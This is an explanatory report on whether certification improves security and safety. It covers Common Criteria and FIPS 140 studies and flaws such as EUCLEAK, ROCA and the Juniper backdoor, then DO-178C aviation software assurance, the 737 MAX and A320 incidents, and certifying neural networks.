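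The whole process still takes a long time. Around 50 modules were waiting for laboratories to address reviewers' comments, and some modules still in laboratory testing had been listed there since March 2024. SafeLogic, a vendor of cryptographic software, submitted a module with post-quantum algorithms on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Reviewers and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it at the end of November.

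NIST hopes automation will save time. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a project to build tools that organisations could use to test their own modules and send the results directly to NIST. NIST's *New Publication* invited comments on a draft design until June 2026. Automation suits known-answer tests, but it would be harder to use for judging a vendor's explanation of its noise source.

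### The end of FIPS 140-2

The backlog mattered more because every older certificate had the same final date. NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, and laboratories began testing against it in September 2020. From April 2022, vendors could still submit corrections to FIPS 140-2 modules, but NIST accepted only submissions that left the certificate's expiry date unchanged.

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's Historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST still reports more than 1,000 active modules on its website, out of more than 5,000 validated since the programme began. The 1,000 figure probably predates the change, since Hurst found only 854 records under FIPS 140-3.

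The modules still worked as they had the day before. Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* explains that agencies may keep using Historical modules in existing systems. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* quotes NIST's advice that agencies "should not include" these modules in new purchases, and warns defence contractors that relying on the old certificates would weaken their evidence in a security audit.

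## Have certified security products proved more secure?

The record is mixed. Certified products that went through stricter evaluations have had about as many flaws as other certified products, but those flaws have been less severe on average. Researchers have also found serious flaws in products certified at some of the highest levels available, and one of these flaws went undetected through about 80 evaluations.

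### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal. They then searched for the certified products in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of known security flaws.

A program compared each certificate's title with the product names in the database. It accepted a match only if the vendor was identical, the version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found 89 percent of the matches correct. The program found a match for only 684 certificates, about 13 percent of the total. The database listed at least one vulnerability for 362 products, of which 88 had active certificates.

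The researchers then compared the products' assurance levels with their vulnerabilities, using Spearman's rank correlation. This method ranks the products twice, for example by EAL and by number of vulnerabilities, and measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. If stricter evaluations lead to fewer or milder flaws, the correlations should be negative. The table shows some of the results for vulnerabilities that became public while the product's certificate was valid.

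| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Specification of functions and interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL was almost unrelated to its number of vulnerabilities. Its correlation with severity was moderate (−0.28), so differences in EAL account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the severity ranking.

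Vulnerability analysis, the part of an evaluation in which the laboratory attacks the product (graded as AVA_VAN), did slightly better than the EAL as a whole, which is encouraging. But version control did just as well, and it is hard to see why better version control alone would make a product's flaws milder. The requirements tend to rise together from one EAL to the next, so the study cannot show which of them made the difference, if any did.

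Flaw remediation, which requires the vendor to have a procedure for receiving flaw reports and fixing the flaws, instead correlates with a higher number of vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested only for negative correlations and reported finding no positive ones, but their figures imply that chance alone would produce a positive correlation this strong less than 1 percent of the time. Vendors with such a procedure may simply report more of their flaws.

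### How far to trust the correlations

The result for the number of vulnerabilities is weaker evidence against certification than it looks. The EAL comparison covered 2,927 products, and the program had found no matching entry in the database for at least three-quarters of them. These products were counted as having no vulnerabilities, although nobody knows how many they had. That many uninformative zeros would hide any relationship between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities unless it was strong.

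The severity result has a different weakness. Only products with at least one vulnerability have an average severity, so this comparison included at most 362 of the more than 5,000 products.

The study excluded smart cards, which go through some of the most demanding evaluations. The vulnerability database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates, because the industry does not use it as its main channel for reporting flaws. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most demanding evaluations, where certification should help most.

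The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people have looked. A popular operating system at EAL4 attracts far more researchers than an obscure network switch at EAL2, so it may have more recorded vulnerabilities even if it is better made. Because the study compared certified products only with each other, it cannot show whether they are more secure than uncertified ones.

About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. A certificate covers a fixed version, so many of these flaws were probably in the product when the laboratory examined it. The other 41 percent were already public. Some may have been harmless because the vendor had patched them or they affected a part outside the evaluation, but the published documents rarely make this clear. The most common types, such as buffer overflows (in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it), were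 also the common ones in open-source software.

### A timing leak that about 80 evaluations missed

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in the part of the market that the correlations leave out. Roche found a way to extract the private key from an Infineon chip used in YubiKeys, small devices that people plug into a computer to prove their identity to a website. The website sends a challenge, and the chip signs it with the key, which should never leave the device.

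Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key from the signature. In Infineon's cryptographic library, the time taken by one step of the signature calculation varied slightly with the secret number. A probe held close to the chip could detect these differences in its electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised the number before this step, but the disguise was too weak.

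An attacker would have to get hold of the device, open its case and record its emissions for a few minutes, then repair the case and return the device to avoid suspicion. Recovering the key took another 24 hours of computing, which Roche thought more engineering could reduce to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, although Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000. The attacker would need separate recordings for each online account and, for many accounts, the victim's password. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against phishing, which requires no physical access.

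The attack is therefore much less dangerous to most users than a flaw that anyone could exploit over the internet. But this kind of chip is meant to resist skilled attackers who have the device in their hands. Roche estimates that the leak existed for more than 14 years and that the affected chips and library went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the top two grades.

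The evaluators had some excuse for missing the flaw. Roche worked on the project on and off for two years and at one point gave it up, whereas ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, and a 2020 paper by other researchers had described it as safe in this respect, so a laboratory working through a list of known attacks had little reason to suspect it.

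But the evaluators had an advantage, since they could read the source code, while Roche had to work out the algorithm from the chip's emissions. The first clue was also easy to see. The length of the step varied from one signature to the next, which Roche found surprising in such a sensitive operation. An evaluator could have questioned that variation without developing the complete attack, which was difficult.

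### Why 80 evaluations were not 80 independent checks

Suppose each evaluation had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the leak. The probability that all 80 would miss it is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be about one in 4,600. So either a single evaluation had very little chance of finding the leak, or the evaluations largely repeated each other's work.

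The certification reports repeat a good deal from earlier evaluations. In February 2020, BSI recertified the model of chip used in YubiKeys at EAL6 (BSI, 2020). The laboratory reused results from the previous evaluation, in 2018, and concentrated on two changes: new user guidance and the removal of one version of the cryptographic library. The YubiKeys used the removed version, but the remaining version had the same flaw, according to a list in *EUCLEAK*, a conference talk on the attack (Roche, 2025). The evaluators concluded that the chip resisted attackers with high attack potential.

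Reusing results for unchanged parts of a product is reasonable, since repeating all the work would cost more and usually find nothing new. But an oversight in the first evaluation then carries over to the next. The same laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, did the 2020 evaluation and further evaluations of Infineon chips in 2025. Its evaluators' experience with these chips is valuable, but they are likely to make the same assumptions each time.

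Even a different laboratory would have worked from much the same list of attacks. Like programmers who write separate versions of a program, evaluators with similar training and instructions can miss the same problems.

### What recertification changed

Roche told Infineon and the German and French authorities about the leak in April 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by July. In October, BSI issued new certificates for three corrected versions of the software in Infineon's trusted platform modules, chips that protect a computer's keys and startup process. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that these products apparently met the criteria only with the new software, and that BSI had found that the German identity card was not vulnerable. In November, the German security consultancy Secorvo (2024) noted that most other potentially affected manufacturers had stayed silent.

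Products already in use were harder to correct. Roche wrote that manufacturers usually cannot update the library on a chip after delivery. Yubico switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners of older YubiKeys cannot install the new version. By March 2025 the oldest affected chip family, which includes the chip in the YubiKey, still had no corrected library.

A product certified since then may still lack the correction. In July 2025, BSI (2025) certified another group of Infineon chips at EAL6 with a choice of four library versions, of which Roche lists one as corrected and three as affected. A second BSI certificate from 2025 also covers both an affected version and a corrected one. According to the July report, no attack with high potential succeeded, provided that customers take all the measures Infineon requires. Infineon may have dealt with the affected versions through these measures.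 Even so, a bank that knows only that its card's chip was certified in 2025 cannot tell which library version the card uses or whether the card's developer took the required measures.

The chips in the earlier Common Criteria example, which BSI's *EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025) certifies under the EU scheme, belong to a family on Roche's list. The list includes a corrected library for that family.

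### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

Researchers had published a more serious flaw in Infineon's library, named ROCA, in 2017. The library's method of choosing numbers for RSA keys left a detectable pattern. For common key sizes, an attacker could use the pattern to work out a private key from the public one, without physical access to the card. The affected products included certified chips and the Estonian identity card, which citizens also use to vote online.

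Janovsky and colleagues traced how the warning reached Estonia. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider sent EU members an incident report that named two vulnerable card products, but not the Estonian card. The report also named a company that had used the flawed component in its products, rather than Infineon, which had made the component. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

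The public certificates contained some of the missing information. The two cards in the Austrian report used Infineon chips with a particular version of the library, and the Estonian card used a different chip with the same version. Following references between certificates would not have been enough to connect the Austrian and Estonian cards, because they had no chip in common. Someone had to identify the library as the problem and search for it. Using their own tool, Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

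Reusing certified components normally saves work and lets specialists examine the hardest parts. ROCA shows that when the specialists miss a flaw, every product built on the component can inherit it along with the certificate.

### When the standard allows the flaw

The evaluators of Infineon's chips missed a violation of the requirements. Other products met the requirements and were still insecure. One example involves a random number generator from 1985 that encrypts the current time with a fixed key. Cohney, Green and Heninger's *Practical State Recovery Attacks against Legacy RNG Implementations* notes that experts had known since 1998 that this key must stay secret. However, neither FIPS 140-2 nor NIST's later descriptions of the generator specified how to create the key.

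A vendor could therefore put the same key in every copy of its product and still get a certificate. Anyone who extracted the key from one copy would have the key for every copy. As in the earlier example of a manufacturer's secret key, testing the output would not reveal the problem.

The researchers found the weakness by reading the public documents that describe each validated module's security. In 12 of them, the vendor had stated that the key was built in. One of the 12 modules was the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls. Cohney, Heninger and Green showed in *The DUHK Attack* that on some older versions, an eavesdropper who recorded the start of a VPN connection could decrypt the traffic. Green estimated in *Attack of the week* (2017) that about 25,000 affected Fortinet devices were in use.

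According to Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification*, NIST kept the generator on its approved list until January 2016, about 18 years after experts knew of the danger. The vendors had disclosed what they were doing, and the validation programme had accepted it. A more careful laboratory might have objected, but no rule would have supported the objection.

The design of another generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, was itself suspect. The NIST standard that included it also specified two fixed points on an elliptic curve, which the generator uses to produce its output. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that anyone who knew a certain mathematical relationship between the points could observe a little output and predict the rest. Whoever chose the points could have arranged to know that relationship, and nobody else can tell from the points whether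 they did.

A vendor could have avoided this danger by generating new points, but modules that needed FIPS 140-2 validation had to use the points in the standard.

### Four causes of failure

These cases fall into four groups: problems outside the evaluation's scope, problems the evaluator missed, problems the standard permitted, and flaws that someone introduced after certification.

| Cause | Examples | What might have prevented it |
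|---|---|---|
| Outside the stated scope | Ivanti's untested VPN function; a network camera on a "trusted" network | A Security Target that matches how customers use the product |
| Missed by the evaluator | ROCA; the timing leak in Infineon's library | More time, or evaluators with different methods |
| Permitted by the standard | Built-in generator keys; Dual_EC_DRBG | Outside review of the standard and quicker withdrawal of weak designs |
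| Introduced after certification | Unauthorised code in Juniper's VPN routers | Strict control over later versions |

The camera in the first row has a Norwegian certificate, and its certification report assumes that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". Janovsky and colleagues think the laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, where many owners would expect an attack. The Windows 2000 certificate was similarly based on the assumption that users were friendly. The evaluators may have done their work correctly in these cases, but buyers still learned little about the likely threats.

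The case in the last row became public in December 2015, when Juniper Networks announced that someone had added unauthorised code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen VPN routers. *Where Did I Leave My Keys* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) explains that the code changed a parameter of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt VPN traffic. An evaluation of an earlier version could not have found this code, because it had not yet been written. But the attackers' job was easier because the router already contained a generator whose design allowed for a backdoor, so the case also belongs partly in the third row.

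A smart card from Athena is also hard to classify as a success or failure of certification. The card used a certified cryptographic library that offered both secure functions and faster ones without protection against power analysis, and the library's documentation described the difference. Researchers who found a timing leak in the card concluded that the card's developer had probably used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card was also certified, and the card's evaluators missed the mistake.

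A higher assurance level mainly helps with the second cause, although its stricter requirements for version control and delivery also make unauthorised changes harder. It does not fix a badly chosen scope or a weak standard. If those causes are common, a product's EAL would be a poor guide to its number of vulnerabilities even if every laboratory did excellent work. Nobody has sorted the 3,114 vulnerabilities in the sec-certs data by cause, so it is unclear how much of the weak correlation these two causes explain.

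### Vendors choose and pay the laboratories

Critics suspect that the evaluators' mistakes have a financial cause. Janovsky and colleagues argue that laboratories have a conflict of interest because vendors pay them, and so have a reason to pass products that should fail. A vendor that finds one laboratory too strict can take its next product to another. The same concern comes up in proposals for auditing AI developers.

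Secrecy makes it harder to check whether certified products are more secure. The evaluation laboratory's methods, tools and detailed results usually remain confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat its work. Janovsky and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Murdoch and colleagues that also blamed a lack of transparency for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 failing to deliver what they promised. More than ten years later, Janovsky and colleagues found that the problem remained.

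They read 25 updates that vendors issued for products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. In one case, the vendor had left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure it stayed switched off. Another update fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was first certified. Several updates dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the scope of the evaluation, with the reasons given only in a confidential report.

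The authorities have safeguards against some of these problems. BSI monitors evaluations, limits how long certificates last, and reserves the right to revoke a certificate if someone discovers an exploitable vulnerability. For the "high" level of the EU scheme, BSI issues German certificates itself, so a commercial laboratory doesn't make the final decision.

There is also a case for confidentiality. Vendors would be much less willing to hand over their source code and chip layouts if the results became public, and a detailed account of a failed attack could help the next attacker. Roche's experience supports this argument. When Infineon offered a chip with the corrected library for checking, Roche declined because the correction would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left the job to the evaluation laboratory, which had access to it.

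None of these cases shows that a laboratory knowingly passed a faulty product to please a customer. Evaluators with little incentive to look further would probably have missed the timing leak, but so would honest ones who shared the field's belief that the algorithm was safe. Monitoring by BSI would not necessarily help in either case, because a reviewer who checks whether laboratories apply the same methods and ratings will not notice a flaw that all of them overlook.

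There is a case for more openness whatever the laboratories' motives. Cohney and colleagues found the built-in keys by reading documents that vendors had to publish, and Roche used BSI's public reports to work out which chips had the leak. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the vendors' analyses of known vulnerabilities and, where possible, automated tests that others can repeat. Vendors could do much of this without revealing their source code.

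## Does aviation's safety record show that grading the process works?

Aviation's safety record is very good, but on its own it does not show that grading the process works. The record would look much the same if backup systems or alert pilots were making up for mistakes in the software. It also provides little evidence about the grading, because nobody has compared level A software with level C software in service. The best defence of the process combines the record with an argument about probability.

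### What the record says

Researchers describe the record slightly differently. Holloway (2013) wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) made the broader claim that nobody had traced a serious incident to faulty software, but he excluded incidents caused by faulty requirements because DO-178C does not cover them. Levy and Perl (2026) repeated the claim only for crashes and relied on an earlier source.

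The easiest claim to defend about aviation's safety record is that investigators have never blamed a fatal airliner crash on software that failed to meet its requirements. Rushby's version of the claim is harder to defend. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) cites an in-flight upset of an Airbus A330 as a case where a small defect had major consequences.

Certified software also has plenty of lesser bugs. Ostrower (2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that many bugs had led US airlines to avoid updating the 737 Max's flight management software. One fault could make an automated guidance system disengage during an aborted landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*.

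Even a record this long cannot confirm the official target of one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby say the Airbus A320 family had made over 150 million flights by 2019. If faulty software caused no crashes on those flights, the 3/p rule puts the rate below one in 50 million flights with 95 percent confidence. At two hours a flight, that is one in 100 million hours, or ten times the target. The calculation also treats three decades of software versions as a single program.

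But a count of crashes leaves out the ones that software prevented. Pilots flying working aircraft into the ground used to be one of the most common kinds of accident. Holloway credits warning systems that depend heavily on software with nearly eliminating it.

### The 737 MAX: correct software, wrong requirements

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as Boeing had specified.

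The specification let MCAS act on a single sensor. Boeing had also rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. A software team working under DO-178C receives both the requirements and the severity rating from other engineers. More rigorous work on the code would only have strengthened the evidence that MCAS met its specification.

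A correct rating could have changed the design. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an FAA requirement that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have broken that rule.

The MAX crashes don't contradict the narrow claim about the record, but that claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because passengers are no safer when the mistake is in the requirements than when it is in the implementation. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point to some evidence that defects in requirements are a bigger problem than defects in implementing them.

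Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the crashes do not discredit the methods, because Boeing was following neither the letter nor the spirit of the safety rules and FAA oversight was weak. They conclude that the methods only work within a genuine safety culture. They may well be right, but then the good record is evidence for DO-178C combined with careful companies and a strong regulator, and an industry that copied only the standard could not expect the same results.

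### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records.

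Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to the elevator and aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to go back from version L104 to L103+, and the European and US authorities made this mandatory the same day. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that intense solar radiation was a possible cause.

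Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Software can limit the damage, for example by comparing several copies of a number before using it, and an update can accidentally weaken such a protection. The SCSC Newsletter (2026), published by a club of safety engineers, acknowledged that it may seem surprising for a software update to make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation, since the flip happens in the hardware. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a mailing-list discussion, one contributor thought people were astonished because the developers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

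Nobody died, so the claim about crashes still stands. But EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) gives the worst case as an elevator movement that could exceed the aircraft's structural strength. A failure like that is catastrophic, which calls for level A software. If the software was at fault, a serious problem got through DO-178C's strictest process, including the analysis that developers must do after a change.

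The kind of mistake is less clear. EASA describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor and does not explain in its directive what had changed in the software. If the code departed from its requirements, this was the kind of failure that has supposedly never caused a crash. If the requirements left out a protection, it was closer to the MAX failure. Either way, the authorities dealt with it through incident reporting and a recall 29 days after the flight, neither of which is part of DO-178C.

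### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

In Explicate '78, Holloway reconstructed DO-178C's unstated argument for why good records of planning, reviews and version control should make anyone believe that a program is safe. Patrick Graydon co-authored the final report.

At level D, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This conclusion rests on the claims that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine what the aircraft's designers asked for, and that the finished program satisfactorily refines those requirements. In the earlier landing gear example, this means that the software team wrote down the 500-foot rule correctly and that the program follows it.

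Both statements are about correctness, and Holloway considers a conclusion about safety justified only if the separate safety process has supplied adequate requirements and set the right software level. Those assumptions failed for the MAX. Holloway also asks whether the safety and software processes can stay separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

Most of the process evidence belongs to what Holloway calls a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence of correctness. At level D it covers planning, checks on the testing, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. Statement coverage gives people a better reason to believe a program is correct, but it does not make the program correct, because a program can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements.

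The reconstructed argument is weakest on how much of this evidence is enough. At level D, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable to their source. Level C adds checks on their algorithms and on whether they follow a written standard. Holloway decided not to guess at the committee's reasons, and often found none in the official documents. Where he found none, the reconstructed argument contains only an assertion that the listed objectives are sufficient.

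The committee may have had no shared reasons to give. According to Holloway, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little about why, and even less about why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. The grading therefore reflects the judgement of experienced people more than a theory of how much each objective contributes.

Rushby also sees a logical problem with grading. If the level A argument is sound and needs all its evidence, it is hard to see how the argument for a lower level can be sound without some of that evidence. Rushby accepts asking for slightly weaker evidence throughout, or restructuring the argument, as DO-178C does at level D by going straight from the high-level requirements to the code.

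### What a study could measure

Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether such standards work. They concluded that little is known about this, or even about what "work" should mean. A standard might reduce uncertainty about a program's behaviour, prevent particular mistakes, keep out incompetent developers, or give an authority the leverage to demand a safer design. Each of these effects would need a different study.

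Graydon and Holloway call reliance on an untested standard an unplanned experiment, in which developers build the software and find out only later whether it was safe. One researcher had claimed that standards had been proven to lower accident rates dramatically in industries such as aviation. Graydon and Holloway found this unconvincing because careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software, without the standard being the cause. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build safe software without the standards.

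The correlation would also be hard to measure. Accidents are rare, the standard has changed over the years, and by some accounts certain assessors are more lenient than others. The workshop's suggestions included these studies:

| Study | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compare defect and incident records for software at different levels | Whether stricter levels go with fewer dangerous faults | Companies keep the data private and count defects differently |
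| Ask assessors how they interpret the same objective | Whether approval means the same thing on different projects | Answers show what people think, not what makes software safe |
| Plant errors in a program and see how many engineers find | Whether a particular kind of review works | Professionals have little time, and students may not be typical |
| Count one known type of fault before and after a new rule | Whether the rule reduced that type of fault | The rule may cause other problems that nobody is counting |

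The most direct test of the grading would be to compare software from different levels. If level A software had no fewer dangerous faults than level C software of similar size and complexity, the extra work required for level A would be hard to justify. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the companies' data and remove identifying details before researchers see it.

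Unlike historical records, experiments with planted errors could show cause and effect. But they would test one technique at a time, and a technique may be more or less effective when combined with others. Even for MC/DC, the strict coverage measure required at level A, Graydon and Holloway found differing opinions and little public data.

### What else could explain the record

Redundancy is probably the strongest rival explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a flight control program reads its sensors and adjusts the controls many times a second. If a rare fault spoils one calculation, the next few cycles usually correct the effect, as they would the effect of a gust of wind. Aircraft also have backup computers that vote or average their results. Engineers install these mainly to survive major failures, but they can also hide small software faults.

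Pilots catch some of the remaining problems. The day before the first MAX crash, a different crew on the same aircraft faced the same malfunction and landed safely. If every crew had done so, MCAS might have stayed in service for years without harming aviation's safety record.

Conservative design and experience probably help as well. Manufacturers tend to reuse software that has flown for years, so a new aircraft contains relatively few untried functions. Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard might work better for past systems than for new ones with more complex processors, more connections or more autonomy.

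Incident reporting then limits how long a fault stays in use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect.

These explanations could all be true, and DO-178C could still play a large part. But if the process removes nearly all the faults, software problems should be rare in service, whereas if other safeguards prevent many of the accidents, software problems should appear regularly but rarely cause accidents. The A320 recall and the bugs in the 737 MAX fit the second pattern better, although a few news reports cannot show how common such problems are.

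### The chance that the software has no dangerous faults

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 how little a clean test record proves. They later developed a more optimistic argument with Rushby, Andrey Povyakalo and others, which starts from the possibility that a program contains no fault that could cause a critical failure.

Suppose that assessors study the process evidence and put the probability of this at c. If the program does have a dangerous fault, each flight has a probability q of triggering it. A fault-free program will survive any number of flights, while a faulty one will survive n independent flights with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Combining the two cases, the chance of n flights without a critical failure is

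c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same, so the total never falls below c. The table shows the result when q is one in a million, both for c = 0.9 and for no confidence from the process.

| Flights | c = 0.9 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 93.7% | 36.8% |
| 10 million | 90.0% | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 90.0% | Practically zero |

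This offers a way around the problem that Butler and Finelli found with testing. Confidence in the process could not directly support a failure rate of one in a billion. If a faulty program were certain to fail, c would have to be at least 0.999999999, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible". They instead use the rule behind the one-in-a-billion rate, that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. For a single type, a 90 percent chance might satisfy the rule.

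A 0.9 probability (c) that an aircraft type has no dangerous fault is not enough for a whole industry. If an authority approves ten types with c = 0.9, it should expect one of them to have such a fault, and the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. The authority therefore also needs evidence that a faulty program would rarely fail.

### How safe flights add to the confidence

Flights without a failure provide some of that evidence. If q were one in 10,000, then 10,000 such flights would raise c from 90 to 96 percent, because a faulty program would probably have failed by then. Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo found the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. The next table applies their method to a program that has completed some flights without a failure.

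| Flights still to come | Worst-case chance of no failure, c = 0.9 | Same, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As many as it has completed | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 9 times as many | 92.9% | 60.3% |
| 99 times as many | 90.5% | 51.6% |

Littlewood and Strigini's earlier formula implies that an observer who started with no opinion would give the program only an even chance of doubling its failure-free record. An observer who starts with 90 percent confidence can put that chance at 97 percent or more, even under the most pessimistic assumption about q.

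Flight tests may provide only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the authority initially needs enough confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole lifetime. If those flights go well, they support a prediction for the next, larger group. Starting from 1,000 flights, five tenfold increases reach 100 million.

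This means the early passengers supply part of the evidence. It also depends on the regulator acting when something goes wrong. After the first MAX crash the fleet kept flying, and the second crash came less than five months later.

The argument also applies to nuclear protection systems, which act only on demand and fail on each demand with probability q(1 − c). Bloomfield and Rushby explain that early nuclear regulators in effect assumed c = 0 and relied on extensive testing to show that q was below one in 1,000. With c = 0.9, the regulators could have reached the same overall figure by showing that q was below one in 100, which takes about a tenth of the testing.

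### Where the 90 percent comes from

So far, confidence in an argument's conclusion comes from human judgement. Rushby shows how hard it is to calculate. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being true, its conclusion has a 90 percent chance. If one of the ten drops to 50 percent, the conclusion drops to 46 percent. With 100 claims at 99 percent each, the conclusion has a 37 percent chance.

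Level A has 71 objectives. If each were an independent claim with a 99 percent chance of being true, c would be 0.49. That is too pessimistic, because many objectives only add confidence, and a program can be correct without meeting them. Using only the 21 that Holloway connected directly with correctness gives 0.81, which is still below 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their conservative calculations may not reach 0.9, and expect people to make the final decision by weighing all the evidence.

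By the same reasoning as the 3/p rule, about 29 independent earlier aircraft types with long service and no dangerous software fault would support c = 0.9 with 95 percent confidence. But aircraft types share suppliers, methods and sometimes code, so they are not independent. The absence of crashes also does not show that the software had no faults, because redundancy and pilots can keep a fault from causing a crash.

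The argument can also become circular. Rushby presents the formula as the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in aviation, and it does show how a high value of c would lead to a good record. But someone who believes c is high only because the record is good cannot then use c to prove that the process caused the record. That would take separate evidence about c, such as a count of the dangerous faults that remain after certification. A separate count for each level would also show whether c rises from level D to level A, as the grading implies.

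## What happened when aviation tried to certify neural networks?

DO-178C is designed for code that engineers write to meet a documented set of requirements. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the network's outputs match a large collection of examples. Several of DO-178C's checks are therefore of little use for neural networks. Regulators have designed replacements, but so far they will consider neural networks only where a failure would do limited harm.

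### Which checks fail

In the earlier landing gear example, a reviewer could find the line of code containing the number 500 and trace it to the requirement for a warning below 500 feet. In a network trained to spot other aircraft in camera images, no single weight corresponds to "spot a helicopter" or any other requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, considered it practically impossible to trace weights to particular functions. Reviewers also cannot read a network to check its accuracy and consistency, as they can with a written design.

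Structural coverage has the opposite problem, because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is a short routine that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and repeats this for each layer, so almost any input runs the whole routine. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that a single random input covered 100 percent of the code. In ordinary software, a forgotten feature shows up as lines that no test has run. If a network mistakes grey gliders for clouds, there is no such line to find, because the mistake is spread across the weights.

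The requirements are also incomplete. Engineers can require the network to detect any aircraft within three kilometres, but the network learns what an aircraft looks like from labelled images. If none of the images shows an aircraft against snow, nobody has specified what the network should do in that case. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that companies train networks on powerful computers but run them on small ones in the aircraft, which can subtly change the results.

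### Why a level D network can pass under the existing rules

Dmitriev and colleagues argued that an applicant could meet every objective for level D, the lowest level with any objectives, without waiting for new rules. They proposed that engineers train the network while designing the wider system, before the software process begins. The software team then receives the trained network with fixed weights and writes code to run it. In DO-178C's terms, the written requirements that guided the training serve as the high-level requirements, and the network itself serves as the low-level requirements.

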